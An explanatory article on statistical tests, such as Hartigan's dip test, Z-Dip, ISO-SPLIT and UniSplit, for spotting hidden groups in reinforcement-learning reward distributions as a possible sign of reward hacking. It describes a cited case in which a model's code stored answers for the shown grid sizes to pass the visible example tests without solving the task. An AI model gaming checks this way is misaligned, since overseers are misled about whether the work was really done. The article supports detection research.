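# Detecting hidden subpopulations in reinforcement learning reward distributions

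## Reward distributions and the groups they can hide

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model attempts a task, a scoring rule gives the attempt a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Some models learn to get high rewards without doing what their designers wanted the reward to measure, which researchers call reward hacking or gaming.

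Gamed attempts may score differently from honest ones. If they do, a plot of all the rewards may have two humps instead of one, and a statistical test could detect the second hump before anyone reads the attempts. The best-known test of this kind is the dip test, which J. A. Hartigan and P. M. Hartigan introduced in 1985. It can give evidence that the rewards did not come from a one-humped distribution. Determining whether the second hump consists of cheating takes much more evidence.

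### How an attempt earns its reward

A language model's task is a prompt, such as a maths question or a programming exercise. One complete attempt at it is a rollout, and each rollout receives one reward. The simplest rewards are pass or fail. In *SCOPE-RL* (2026), a method for training models to reason, the basic reward is 1 if the final answer matches the correct one and 0 otherwise, but the method accepts any single number as the reward. That number might come from a reward model, a second neural network trained to predict which responses people prefer.

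What drives the training is how a reward compares with others. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, generates several rollouts for the same prompt and gives each one an "advantage":

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group}}$$

A positive advantage makes similar responses more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. Suppose we sample sixteen rollouts on one problem, and fifteen earn 0 while one earns 1. The mean is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.24, so the success gets an advantage of about 3.9 and each failure gets about −0.26. The formula doesn't take into account how the success came about, so training reinforces it even if it was a trick.

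When every rollout in a group earns the same reward, the standard deviation is zero, and standard implementations set all the advantages to zero, so the group contributes nothing to the update. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) gives the example of a hard question on which all eight rollouts fail.

### A simple case of gaming

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained small language models on LeetCode programming exercises and left a loophole in the scoring. In one version, the prompt displayed a few example tests, and code that passed only those examples earned as much reward as code that passed the full test suite. One rollout, for a function about colouring a grid, stored the answers for three grid sizes and returned zero for every other size. A program like that can pass the examples without solving the problem.

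Their reward gave half a point for code that compiles and three more points for passing either the full suite or the weaker check. The possible rewards are therefore 0, 0.5 and 3.5, and honest and gamed successes both earn 3.5. Gamed outcomes that earn the same rewards as honest ones cannot form a separate peak, however many there are. Under other scoring rules, an exploit might score well above honest work or between the usual reward values, and the shape of the distribution could then reveal it.

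### What the average leaves out

Consider twelve invented rewards on a scale from 0 to 10:

1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 7, 8, 8, 9

Their average is 4.5, yet no rollout scored between 4 and 7. Eight of them sit in a low cluster with an average of 2.75, and four sit in a high cluster with an average of 8. Suppose the overall average climbs to about 5.4 during training. Every rollout might have improved by 0.9 points, or the scores within each cluster might have stayed the same while the high cluster grew from a third of the rollouts to half. Someone watching only the average could not tell these apart, and the difference matters a lot if the high cluster consists of gamed rollouts. *The bixplot* (2025), which proposes a new plot for data with more than one peak, notes that the median and quartiles can also hide separate groups.

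Averages also hide such splits in real training. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) compares how often models solve problems before and after reinforcement learning. On average, training helped with hard prompts. But among prompts that the original model had solved only once in 128 to 256 attempts, the results split. Success rates on those that training "unlocked" rose by a median factor of two to seven, depending on the models, while a minority, 2–3% of the prompts the original model could solve, fell to no successes at all. On these, the trained models kept converging on a single wrong answer. Wrong answers earn no reward, so this hidden group was not a result of gaming.

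### One prompt, one batch, or many runs

A reward distribution is the spread of scores over a set of outcomes. The set needs to be stated, because the meaning of a second peak depends on which outcomes the set includes.

When all the rollouts come from one prompt, task difficulty is constant, so a second peak has to come from differences between the responses or from how the scorer treats them. Gaming could produce it, but so could a mix of right and wrong answers. In *Sample, Don't Search*, Faria and Smith (2025) had a model write 1,024 responses to each of nine grade-school maths problems and scored them with a reward model. The scores for each problem formed two peaks, and the pattern held for all three reward models they used. The model that wrote the responses had not been through reinforcement learning, so the peaks appeared without any training that could have taught it to game the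 scorer. Faria and Smith suspect that the peaks reflect how reward models are trained, since the objective pushes preferred and rejected responses apart. They did not test this, and a split between right and wrong answers might look much the same.

*Expand and Prune* (2025), a study of GRPO in generative models, describes rewards for a single prompt that mostly cluster around the group's average, so reward distributions do not always have two peaks.

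Pooling rollouts over a training batch brings in differences between prompts. In the default setup of Deng and colleagues, each training step used 16 prompts with 16 rollouts each, giving 256 rewards. If half the prompts are easy and half are nearly impossible, the pooled rewards will cluster at both ends of the scale even if no single prompt's rewards have two peaks. In that case, a second peak may reflect the choice of prompts more than the model's behaviour.

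A reward distribution can also be made up of whole training runs, with each run contributing a single score, such as its average reward at the end. Runs that differ only in seed are repeated trials of one setup. The seed is the number that fixes a run's randomness, including which rollouts the model generates. Two peaks in the scores of such runs would mean that the same recipe tends to end at one of two reward levels. Gaming is a plausible cause. Deng and colleagues repeated each of eight recipes with ten seeds, and the step at which half the rollouts were hacks varied from run to run. If all ten runs of a recipe were stopped at the same step, some might already have passed that point while others had not. But a run can also score low because training stalled or broke down. It is also hard to collect many runs. One run of their larger model took roughly 49 GPU-hours, so ten would take about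 490, whereas a single training step supplies 256 rollouts.

Groups that are visible in the rewards of individual rollouts can disappear when those rewards are averaged by run. Suppose the twelve invented rewards came from one run, and every other run had the same mix of low and high rollouts. The run averages would form a single peak near 4.5, with no sign of two groups.

### Peaks, mixtures and tests

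The density of a distribution is a curve that is highest where rewards are most common. The area under the curve between two values is the share of rewards that fall between them. A mode is a peak of the density, and an antimode is the lowest point between two peaks. A distribution with one mode is unimodal. A smooth density curve fitted to the twelve rewards would have modes near 3 and 8 and an antimode between 4 and 7.

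A mixture is what results from pooling two or more groups in given shares. If one process produces the low rewards and another the high ones, the density of the whole is

$$f(x) = \tfrac{2}{3} f_{\text{low}}(x) + \tfrac{1}{3} f_{\text{high}}(x)$$

The groups that make up a mixture are called subpopulations, and they don't always form separate peaks, or modes. *Detecting Bimodality in Astronomical Datasets* gives an example with 300 simulated values from two groups whose means differed by 2.25. The histogram did not have two obvious peaks, but a mixture-fitting algorithm still separated the groups with high confidence. A test that looks only for extra modes can therefore miss subpopulations.

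A histogram's shape also depends on the width of its bars. The empirical distribution function, which gives the share of the sample at or below each value, avoids this problem. For the twelve rewards, it reaches 0.5 at a score of 3 and 0.67 at a score of 4, stays flat until 7, and then climbs to 1 at a score of 9. The cumulative curve of a unimodal distribution gets steadily steeper up to the mode and steadily flatter after it (convex, then concave). A curve that climbs, goes flat and climbs again does not have this shape. The dip measures how far the sample's curve is from the nearest unimodal one.

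Small samples have flat stretches by chance, so a test is needed. A test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that the data might contradict. *Z-Dip* (2025) gives the dip test's null hypothesis as the claim that the rewards come from a unimodal distribution. The alternative is only that they do not, and it does not specify two peaks or two groups.

*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines the p-value as the probability of a test statistic at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation were correct. If a computer drew 1,000 samples of twelve from a suitable one-peaked distribution, and 30 of them had a dip at least as large as the real sample's, the p-value would be about 0.03. Analysts usually reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is at or below a threshold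 fixed in advance, commonly 0.05.

A p-value is calculated as if every assumption were true, so a small one does not identify which assumption failed, as Greenland and colleagues stress. The rewards might really have more than one peak, or the analyst might have treated related rollouts as independent, or tried several ways of slicing the data and reported the most striking one. A large p-value does not prove that there is a single peak either. How strongly it supports that conclusion depends on the test's power, the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when some stated alternative is true. If the test rejected the null hypothesis in only 40 of every 100 samples of twelve from the two-thirds and one-third mixture above, its power would be 40%, and a failure to reject would be weak evidence for a single peak.

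### From a second peak to a finding of gaming

Getting from a significant dip test to a claim of reward hacking takes four steps:

1. The rewards do not come from a unimodal distribution.
2. Therefore two groups of outcomes exist, produced by different processes.
3. Therefore a cut point, a score that divides the sample in two, separates those groups.
4. Therefore one of the groups consists of gamed outcomes.

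None of these claims follows from the one before it, so each needs its own evidence. The dip test addresses only the claim that the rewards are not unimodal.

Even careful people can easily run the steps together. Pant and Yu (2026), in *Coopetition-Gym v1*, a set of test environments for systems with several learning agents, sensibly decided to report that training runs fall into two clusters only if a dip test gave a p-value below 0.05. In one environment, they had 16 runs for each of three algorithms, with p-values of 0.0036, 0.0050 and 0.349. For the two algorithms with small p-values, they concluded that the test supported a mechanism, "bimodal convergence", in which training settles into one of two end states. But they had reached 16 runs per algorithm by pooling runs trained under different reward settings. If the settings themselves shifted scores, the pooled scores could form two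 clusters without this mechanism, and the dip test would still reject unimodality. They described the third algorithm's returns as unimodal with high variance, but a p-value of 0.349 from 16 runs cannot establish that the returns are unimodal.

The mistake is common. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies of how students, researchers and other professionals read statistical results, and finds widespread misunderstandings in every group. One error it describes is the belief that rejecting a null hypothesis confirms the theory that prompted the test.

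This reasoning can fail in many ways when applied to rewards. A distribution that is not unimodal might have three peaks, or its peaks might come from a scoring rule that allows only a few values, like the 0, 0.5 and 3.5 above. Even if two groups exist, they may overlap. Any cut between 4 and 7 divides the twelve invented rewards the same way, but if both groups sometimes produced a 5 or a 6, every cut would put some outcomes on the wrong side. Even when the division is clean, we still don't know what the high group did to earn its scores.

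Answering that question requires information beyond the reward. Deng and colleagues ran each program on tests that the prompt had not shown. In the version with visible examples, they labelled a program a hack only if it passed every example and failed all the other tests.

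## How the dip test works

A test for a single peak needs only the rewards, whereas a finding of gaming needs other evidence too. *The Dip Test of Unimodality* (Hartigan and Hartigan, 1985) bases its test on one vertical distance, called the dip.

### The dip as a distance

Let $F_n$ be the empirical distribution function of $n$ rewards, and let $G$ be the cumulative curve of any unimodal distribution. The largest vertical gap between the two curves measures how badly $G$ fits the sample. The dip is the smallest value this worst gap can take over all possible choices of $G$:

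$$D(F_n) = \inf_{G\ \text{unimodal}} \; \sup_x \, |F_n(x) - G(x)|$$

Here "sup" takes the largest gap over all scores $x$, and "inf" takes the smallest result over all unimodal curves.

The cumulative curve of a unimodal distribution is convex and then concave because its slope at any score is the density there, which rises up to the peak and falls after it. MIT's *Unimodality and the Dip Statistic* (2015), a course handout that works through the Hartigans' theorems, also proves the converse: any cumulative curve that is convex up to some point and concave after it belongs to a unimodal distribution. The test can therefore search for the closest $G$ among all curves with this shape, without assuming that the rewards follow a normal curve or any other formula.

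A uniform distribution has a flat density, so its cumulative curve is a straight line. This is a borderline case, but it counts as unimodal because a straight line is both convex and concave. A unimodal distribution may also put positive probability on one exact score, but only at its mode, which is the only place its cumulative curve can jump.

### An exact example with two blocks

Suppose half the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and $w$ and the other half between $1-w$ and 1, with a gap in the middle. The cumulative curve $F$ rises from 0 to ½ across the left block, stays at ½ across the gap, and rises to 1 across the right block.

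Let $G$ be any unimodal curve that stays within $d$ of $F$ everywhere. $F$ rises by ½ across each block. $G$ can start a block at most $d$ above $F$ and finish it at most $d$ below $F$, so it rises by at least $\tfrac12 - 2d$, and its average slope over the block is at least $(\tfrac12 - 2d)/w$.

A density with one peak cannot be lower in the gap than in the blocks on both sides. $G$ must therefore keep at least this slope across the gap, which has width $1-2w$. But $F$ is flat there, so $G$ can rise by at most $2d$, from $d$ below to $d$ above. Putting these together gives

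$$\frac{(\tfrac12 - 2d)(1-2w)}{w} \le 2d \quad\Longrightarrow\quad d \ge \frac{1-2w}{4(1-w)}$$

One curve achieves this bound. Set $d$ equal to the right-hand side and draw the straight line $G(x) = d + (1-2d)x$, extended at each end until it reaches 0 and 1. The line is $d$ above $F$ at 0, $d$ below it at $w$, $d$ above it at $1-w$ and $d$ below it at 1, and it is no further away anywhere else. So the dip is exactly

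$$D = \frac{1-2w}{4(1-w)}$$

For $w = 0.1$, the dip is 0.222. It falls to 0.167 at $w = 0.25$ and 0.083 at $w = 0.4$, and it reaches 0 at $w = 0.5$, where the blocks meet and form a uniform distribution. As the blocks shrink towards single points, the dip approaches 0.25.

The same argument applies to unequal blocks. If the smaller block holds a share $p$ of the rewards, the dip is $p(1-2w)/(2(1-w))$. This is about $p/2$ when the blocks are very narrow, so a small group produces a small dip no matter how far it is from the larger one.

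### The range of the statistic

No distribution has a dip above 0.25. MIT's proof splits the distribution at its median, so at most half the probability lies on either side. On each side, the cumulative curve of a unimodal distribution can stay within half of that amount, which is at most 0.25. A sample reaches this maximum when half its rewards take one value and half take another.

The lower limit comes from the steps in the sample's curve. $F_n$ jumps by at least $1/n$ at every observed score, while $G$ can jump at only one. At any other observed score, the error is smallest when $G$ passes through the middle of the jump, and it is still at least $1/(2n)$, so even a sample that looks perfectly one-peaked has a dip of at least this size. Maechler (2024) notes in *Hartigan's Dip Test Statistic for Unimodality*, the manual for the standard R package, that the dip never exceeds this minimum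 with three rewards or fewer. The test therefore needs at least four rewards.

The exception is a group in which every reward is identical. Such a distribution is unimodal, so its dip is 0 by definition, though the R package returns $1/(2n)$ by default.

### Computing it

It is impossible to try every unimodal curve, so Hartigan (1985), in *Computation of the Dip Statistic to Test for Unimodality*, published an algorithm that uses two other curves instead. The greatest convex minorant is the highest convex curve that never goes above $F_n$, and the least concave majorant is the lowest concave curve that never goes below it. They look like strings pulled tight against the steps of $F_n$, the minorant from below and the majorant from above.

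If $G$ only had to be convex, the answer would be simple: take the minorant and raise it by half of its largest gap from $F_n$. A concave $G$ works the same way, with the majorant lowered instead. A unimodal curve is convex on the left and concave on the right, so the algorithm also has to find where to switch. The version in ClustPy, a Python library for clustering, does this in six steps:

1. Sort the rewards, and start with an interval running from the lowest to the highest.
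2. Draw the minorant and the majorant over the interval. Both consist of straight segments between data points.
3. Find where the two curves are furthest apart. Shrink the interval so that it runs from the minorant's nearest corner at or to the left of that place to the majorant's nearest corner at or to the right.
4. In the piece removed on the left, measure the largest gap between the sample's curve and the minorant. In the piece removed on the right, do the same with the majorant. Keep the largest gap found so far.
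5. Repeat from step 2 until the two curves are closer together than the recorded gap, or until the interval stops shrinking.
6. Halve the recorded gap to get the dip.

For the twelve invented rewards (1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 7, 8, 8, 9), the minorant on the first pass has corners at scores of 1, 2, 8 and 9, and the majorant has corners at 1, 3, 4 and 9. They are furthest apart at 4, so the interval shrinks to the stretch from 2 to 4. In the piece removed on the right, the majorant runs straight from 8/12 at a score of 4 to 12/12 at a score of 9. Just below 7, the majorant is at 10.4/12 and the sample's curve is at 8/12, a gap of 2.4/12, or 0.2. The next pass produces no larger gap, and the interval closes on the three rewards of 3. The dip is half the largest gap, or 0.1.

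The definition gives the same answer. The closest unimodal curve has its mode at 3. Between 4 and 7 the sample's curve is flat, but the unimodal curve must keep rising, so it starts that stretch 0.1 too low and ends it 0.1 too high. The interval left at the end, called the modal interval, marks the steepest part of the curve. Here it lies inside the low cluster, so it doesn't show where to separate the two clusters.

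Sorting takes time proportional to $n \log n$, and *Extension of the Dip-test Repertoire* (Bauer, Leiber and colleagues, 2023) reports that the rest of the test takes time proportional to $n$. Running the test on every training batch takes almost no compute compared with generating the rollouts.

Old software deserves more caution. According to Maechler's manual, the original Fortran code had a misplaced bracket, which a user reported in 2003. The error produced different dips for a sample and its mirror image, and some results close to 1, four times the possible maximum. *HartigansDipTest* (Mechler, 2002), a MATLAB translation of the same code, adds a check because perfectly unimodal data sent the original into an endless loop. A quick way to catch the bracket error is to reverse the sign of every reward and confirm that the dip stays the same.

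### Why the uniform distribution serves as the null

To interpret a dip of 0.1, we need to know how large a dip chance alone would produce. That depends on the distribution, and the null hypothesis allows every unimodal one, so the Hartigans chose the uniform distribution to represent them all.

A normal distribution's cumulative curve bends clearly upwards and then downwards, and small random wobbles in a sample rarely undo this convex-then-concave shape. A uniform distribution's curve is straight, so any wobble can break the shape. Uniform samples therefore tend to have larger dips than samples from other one-peaked distributions. If a sample's dip is surprisingly large even for uniform data, it should be more surprising for data with a definite peak.

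Sources disagree about whether the uniform distribution is the worst case. Hartigan and Hartigan's abstract describes it as the "asymptotically least favorable" unimodal distribution, meaning the hardest to tell apart from non-unimodal ones in large samples. MIT's *Comments on the Unadjusted Dip Test Quantile Table* (2012) calls that a very plausible conjecture. Mächler, in *Dip Test Distributions, P-values, and other Explorations*, writes that the Hartigans showed the uniform is not quite the worst case. In practice, the 5% error rate is close to an upper limit, and the real rate is usually far lower. Bauer and colleagues drew one normal sample of 500 values and another of 20,000, and both had a p-value of 0.99.

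Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by a positive constant, doesn't change the dip, so uniform samples on [0, 1] can be the reference for rewards on any range. A nonlinear transformation can change the dip. For example, a steep S-shaped function that maps rewards into the range from 0 to 1 can pile them up at both ends and turn one peak into two. A difference between dips measured before and after a change in the reward formula may therefore come from the formula itself.

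### From a dip to a p-value

When the null distribution is uniform, the p-value is the probability that $n$ independent uniform draws have a dip at least as large as the observed one. This probability has no simple exact formula, so analysts either simulate a few thousand uniform samples or look it up in a table built from such simulations.

The Hartigans' 1985 table used 9,999 simulated samples for each of 13 sample sizes from 4 to 200. The table in Maechler's R package uses 1,000,001 for each size and covers sizes up to 72,000. By MIT's calculation, a tabulated p-value of 0.05 is accurate to within about 0.0004. A new simulation with the package's default of 2,000 samples would be accurate only to within about 0.01.

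Bauer and colleagues replaced the table with a formula fitted to their own simulations, which covered sizes up to 150,000:

$$p \approx 1 - \left[0.6\,(1+1.6E)^{1/1.6} + 0.4\,(1+0.2E)^{1/0.2}\right]^{-1}$$

$$E = e^{6.5 - bD}, \qquad b = 17.308\sqrt{n} + 12.049$$

Solving it for $p = 0.05$ gives the dip that a sample must reach to be significant at the usual threshold:

| Number of rewards, $n$ | 5% critical value of the dip | Critical value × √n |
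|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.116 | 0.46 |
| 20 | 0.106 | 0.47 |
| 50 | 0.070 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.051 | 0.51 |
| 200 | 0.037 | 0.52 |
| 256 | 0.033 | 0.52 |
| 500 | 0.024 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 0.017 | 0.53 |

These are good approximations. For 100 rewards, the formula gives a 10% critical value of 0.0470. The value in the simulated table, which Maechler gives in the mailing-list exchange *p-values for the dip test*, is 0.0471.

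For the twelve invented rewards, the dip of 0.1 is below the 5% critical value of about 0.13 and has a p-value of about 0.34. The two clusters look obvious, but about a third of one-peaked samples of this size would have a dip at least as large. (The earlier figure of 30 samples in 1,000 was hypothetical. The real count would be nearer 340.)

The last column of the table changes slowly because critical values fall roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$. The share of a sample at or below a given score varies by chance, with a standard deviation of at most $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. If the true distribution is unimodal, its cumulative curve is one of the candidates for $G$, so the dip cannot exceed the largest gap between the sample's curve and the true one. That gap shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. For uniform samples, the Hartigans proved the stronger result that $\sqrt{n}\,D$ converges to a fixed distribution as $n$ grows.

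The scaling also lets analysts estimate critical values for sample sizes missing from a table. The Hartigans' example had 63 ratings of faculty quality in statistics departments, with a dip of 0.0595. Multiplying the 10% critical value for 100 observations by $\sqrt{100/63}$ gives a critical value of 0.0593 for 63 observations. The dip is slightly larger, so the p-value is just under 0.10. Mächler's more careful interpolation gives a p-value of 0.087.

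Using the wrong row of the table can change whether a result is significant. Christian (2009), in *Hartigan's Dip test*, answered a user who had a dip of 0.074 from 33 observations. The p-value was between 0.1 and 0.2 in the row for 30 observations, but between 0.02 and 0.05 in the row for 50. Bauer and colleagues' formula gives a p-value of about 0.15 for 33 observations.

When a distribution is not unimodal, the dip of its samples approaches the dip of the distribution itself as $n$ grows, such as 0.222 for the two blocks with $w = 0.1$, while the critical value keeps falling towards zero. With a large enough sample, the test will therefore reject unimodality however slight the true departure, even if the second peak is too small to matter. For a distribution that really has one peak, the rejection rate stays at about 5% or below, so *Z-Dip* is misleading when it describes the extra rejections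 as a growing number of false positives.

Rejecting unimodality can mean little when rewards are pass-or-fail, because the scoring rule allows only two values and we know before running the test that the rewards are not unimodal. Since every reward falls at exactly one of two values, the dip is half the share of the rarer outcome. In a batch of 256 rewards, 17 successes give a dip of 0.0332, just above the critical value of 0.0327. The test would therefore reject unimodality on almost every batch of that size with at least 17 successes and 17 failures.

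### Z-Dip

A raw dip is hard to read without knowing $n$. A dip of 0.1 is unremarkable among 20 rewards and nearly six times the critical value among 1,000. Di Martino, Cinelli and Cerqueti designed *Z-Dip* to put samples of different sizes on one scale:

$$Z_n = \frac{D(F_n) - \mu_n}{\sigma_n}$$

Here $\mu_n$ and $\sigma_n$ are the mean and standard deviation of the dip in uniform samples of size $n$. Both are estimated from 20,000 simulated samples at each of 183 sizes between 4 and 72,000, and interpolated for sizes in between. A score of 2 means that the dip is two standard deviations above the mean for uniform samples of the same size.

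They call a sample multimodal when $Z_n$ exceeds 1.85. To set that cutoff, they found the value of $Z_n$ that corresponds to a p-value of 0.05 at each sample size from 20 upwards. These values barely changed with sample size, and 1.85 is near the top of their range. They compare it to 1.96, the usual cutoff for a normal distribution, but 1.96 is for two-sided tests. Only large dips count against unimodality, so the right comparison is the one-sided cutoff, 1.645. Since 1.85 is higher, it suggests that large dips are more common in uniform samples than a normal distribution would predict.

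Using $Z_n$ leads to nearly the same decisions as the original test, but it is more convenient for monitoring thousands of reward distributions of different sizes because one number replaces a table of critical values. However, $Z_n$ does not measure how separate two groups are. When the rewards have more than one peak, it grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, so collecting four times as many rollouts roughly doubles the score even if the model's behaviour hasn't changed. Di Martino and colleagues suggest averaging scores over small random subsamples to limit this effect. In large samples, the raw dip is the better guide to the size of the departure from a single peak because it settles at a fixed value.

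### What the p-value does not say

In *On Bactrian glitch-size distributions*, Anantharaman and Bhattacharya (2025) applied the dip test to the sizes of 53 sudden increases recorded in the rotation speed of a pulsar, a spinning neutron star. The dip was 0.053 and the p-value was 0.313, and they concluded that the distribution was "roughly 70 percent likely to be bimodal".

The p-value doesn't support that figure, because it was calculated by assuming that the data came from a uniform distribution and so cannot be the probability that this assumption is true. It means that about 31% of uniform samples of that size have a dip of 0.053 or more. Bauer and colleagues' formula gives a median dip of 0.048 for such samples, so the observed value is close to typical for data without two peaks. Bauer and colleagues also misinterpret the p-value, describing it as a probability for the sample to be unimodal.

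To get the probability that a distribution has more than one peak, we would need to know how common such distributions are and how often the test detects them. Suppose an analyst tests the reward distributions from 1,000 tasks, and 100 of them have more than one peak. If the test has 60% power, about 60 of those 100 will have a p-value of 0.05 or less. Up to 45 of the 900 distributions with one peak will too. As many as 43% of the significant results could then be false alarms.

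The pulsar's jumps may still come from a distribution with two peaks. Anantharaman and Bhattacharya fitted several distributions to the same 53 jumps, and the ones with two components fitted best, even after a penalty for their extra parameters. The dip test neither confirmed nor ruled out that result.

In the two-block example, the dip test can miss a real gap if the sample is small. With $w = 0.45$, the middle tenth of the reward scale is empty, yet the dip of the distribution is only 0.045. A sample of 20 rewards must have a dip of 0.106 to be significant, and most samples of that size would have a smaller one. With 1,000 rewards, the critical value is 0.017, and the test would almost never miss the gap.

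## From a significant dip to a cut point

Suppose a dip test on 1,000 rewards gives a p-value of 0.001. Next, we want to read the attempts in the high group, so we need to know which attempts belong to it. As Magland and Barnett (2015) point out in *Unimodal clustering using isotonic regression*, the dip test accepts or rejects unimodality but doesn't give a boundary between the groups.

Magland and Barnett developed ISO-SPLIT to sort electrical signals from a retina into groups, ideally one per neuron, without tuning the method for each recording. Its core is a one-dimensional procedure that tests for a second peak and, if it finds one, returns a cut point.

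### Finding a gap that is too wide

The procedure sorts the $n$ rewards so that $x_1 \le \dots \le x_n$ and computes the spacing $s_j = x_{j+1} - x_j$ between each pair of neighbours. Rewards are closer together where the density is high, so the density between two neighbours is roughly $1/(n s_j)$. In a one-peaked distribution, spacings tend to shrink towards the peak and grow after it. A valley between two groups produces wider spacings than a one-peaked distribution would at the same position.

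1. Fit the spacings with a sequence $t_j$ that falls to a minimum and then rises, choosing the one with the smallest total squared error. This is down-up isotonic regression.
2. Treat the reciprocals of the fitted spacings as a density, and integrate it to get a unimodal cumulative curve $F$.
3. Find the largest vertical distance between $F$ and the sample's own curve. If it is above $1.2/\sqrt{n}$, reject unimodality.
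4. After a rejection, divide each spacing by its fitted value.
5. Fit these ratios with a sequence that rises to a maximum and then falls, and cut at its peak.

The fitting can be done by hand, by replacing neighbouring values that break the required order with their average until the order holds. To find the turning point, the software does this from left to right and again from right to left, then picks the position where the sum of the two errors is smallest.

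Tied rewards have a spacing of zero, which would mean infinite density, so the ties in the twelve rewards need to be spread out slightly. This gives 1, 1.8, 2.2, 2.7, 3, 3.3, 3.8, 4.2, 7, 7.8, 8.2 and 9.

| Gap | Spacing $s_j$ | Fitted $t_j$ | Ratio $s_j/t_j$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 1.8 to 2.2 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 2.2 to 2.7 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 1.11 |
| 2.7 to 3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
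| 3 to 3.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 3.3 to 3.8 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 1.11 |
| 3.8 to 4.2 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 4.2 to 7 | 2.8 | 1.20 | 2.33 |
| 7 to 7.8 | 0.8 | 1.20 | 0.67 |
| 7.8 to 8.2 | 0.4 | 1.20 | 0.33 |
| 8.2 to 9 | 0.8 | 1.20 | 0.67 |

The fitted spacings have to rise after the peak at 3, but the gap of 2.8 comes before three narrower ones. The fit therefore replaces all four with their average, 1.2.

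The integrated curve $F$ assigns probability $s_j/(11t_j)$ to each gap. At a score of 7, $F$ is 9.33/11, or 0.85, while the sample's curve just below 7 is 8/12, or 0.67. The distance of 0.18 is below the threshold of $1.2/\sqrt{12} = 0.35$, so the procedure stops without returning a cut. This agrees with the dip test, which gave the original twelve rewards a p-value of about 0.34. With 50 rewards, the threshold would be 0.17, and the same distance would be enough to reject.

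If the test had rejected the null hypothesis, the ratios would have placed the cut between 4.2 and 7, where the fitted peak is 2.33. The midpoint of that gap is 5.6.

Cutting at the widest gap can separate a single outlier from the rest, because spacings also widen in the tails of a distribution with one peak. For example, adding a thirteenth reward of 12 makes the gap from 9 to 12 the widest, so the cut would isolate that one reward. The down-up fit allows for wide gaps at the edges. Its fitted spacing for this gap is 3, which gives a ratio of 1, so the gap from 4.2 to 7 still has the highest ratio.

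The constant 1.2 doesn't correspond to a stated false alarm rate. Magland and Barnett checked it by clustering simulated two-dimensional data with six true groups. Accuracy was 63% with a constant of 0.9, stayed between 87% and 91% from 1.2 to 2.0, and was 64% at 2.3. The threshold can be roughly converted to a dip. Where there is a valley, the fitted curve lies mostly to one side of the sample's curve, and the procedure doesn't halve the distance between them as the dip calculation does. Its distance is therefore about twice the dip, and the threshold is equivalent to a dip of about $0.6/\sqrt{n}$. For 1,000 rewards, the formula of Bauer and colleagues gives that dip a p-value of about 0.02. The real false alarm rate could be higher, because a least-squares fit is not always the closest unimodal curve.

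### Ties and the noise that breaks them

For scores on a grid, Magland and Barnett suggest adding random offsets. The width of the offsets can determine the result. *Selective Clustering Annotated using Modes of Projections* (Greene, Finak and Gottardo, 2018) describes SCAMP, a clustering method that replaces each tied value with a random draw from a uniform distribution that extends halfway to the next value on either side.

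With pass-or-fail rewards, this spreads the failures evenly over 0 to 0.5 and the passes over 0.5 to 1. The resulting density is flat with a single step in the middle, so it is unimodal whatever the pass rate. Offsets of 0.01 would have left two narrow spikes, and with enough rewards of each kind, any of these tests would reject unimodality. Anyone who breaks ties in a reward distribution should therefore report how wide the offsets were.

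### Small groups and repeated tests

Suppose 20 of 1,000 rewards come from an exploit and score far above the other 980. As with the dip, the group's small share limits the distance used in ISO-SPLIT's test, so here the distance can't be much more than 0.02. That is below the threshold of 0.038, so the test doesn't detect the group.

To fix this, Magland and Barnett test segments at the edges of the sorted sample. They take the lowest 4 rewards, then the lowest 8, 16, 32 and so on, and do the same from the top. The procedure stops at the first segment that fails the test for a single peak and returns that segment's cut point. In this example, the top 32 rewards contain the 20 gamed ones and 12 honest ones. If the gap is wide compared with the spread on either side of it, the distance will approach 12/32, or 0.375, well above the threshold of 0.21 for 32 rewards.

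Running more tests raises the chance of a false alarm. A batch of 256 rewards has two segments of each of seven sizes, from 4 to 256, but both segments of 256 are the whole sample, so there are 13 different tests. The two tests on four rewards can never reject, because their threshold is 0.6 and the distance can't exceed 0.5. If the other 11 were independent and each had a 5% false alarm rate, together they would split 43% of samples from a borderline one-peaked distribution. At 2% each, they would split 20%. The combined rate should be somewhat lower, because overlapping segments share rewards and their results are therefore correlated. Magland and Barnett didn't measure it, and they leave the rate of false splits in the full algorithm to further work.

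To hold the combined false-positive rate at 5%, an analyst can draw several thousand uniform samples of 256, run the whole series of tests on each, and record each sample's largest value of the distance times the square root of the segment size. The value that only 5% of the samples exceed then replaces 1.2 as the threshold. This makes each individual test stricter, so the procedure is less able to find small groups.

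The procedure tries small segments first and stops at the first rejection, so a chance gap among the top 16 rewards could set the cut even when the sample has a much larger valley elsewhere. It helps to check which segment triggered the rejection before using the cut.

### Valleys, antimodes and modal intervals

Chasani and Likas (2024), in *Statistical Modeling of Univariate Multimodal Data*, also look for valleys, but they use the corners of the convex minorant and concave majorant from the dip calculation. There is at least one valley between two successive corners of the same curve unless the rewards between them are spread evenly. Their algorithm, UniSplit, picks the stretch where the sample's curve is furthest from a straight line and narrows it until it contains a single valley.

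The cut then goes halfway between the point of greatest deviation and one end of the stretch, which is the left end for a valley to the right of the main peak. In the twelve adjusted rewards, the majorant has successive corners at 4.2 and 9, and the greatest deviation is at 7, so the cut would be at 5.6. This is also the midpoint of the gap ISO-SPLIT selected, although with so few rewards UniSplit's test for even spacing would also fail to reject.

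UniSplit repeats the process on both sides of each cut until every part has one peak. Small irregularities in the tails can produce unnecessary cuts, so a final step merges neighbouring parts whenever their union has only one peak.

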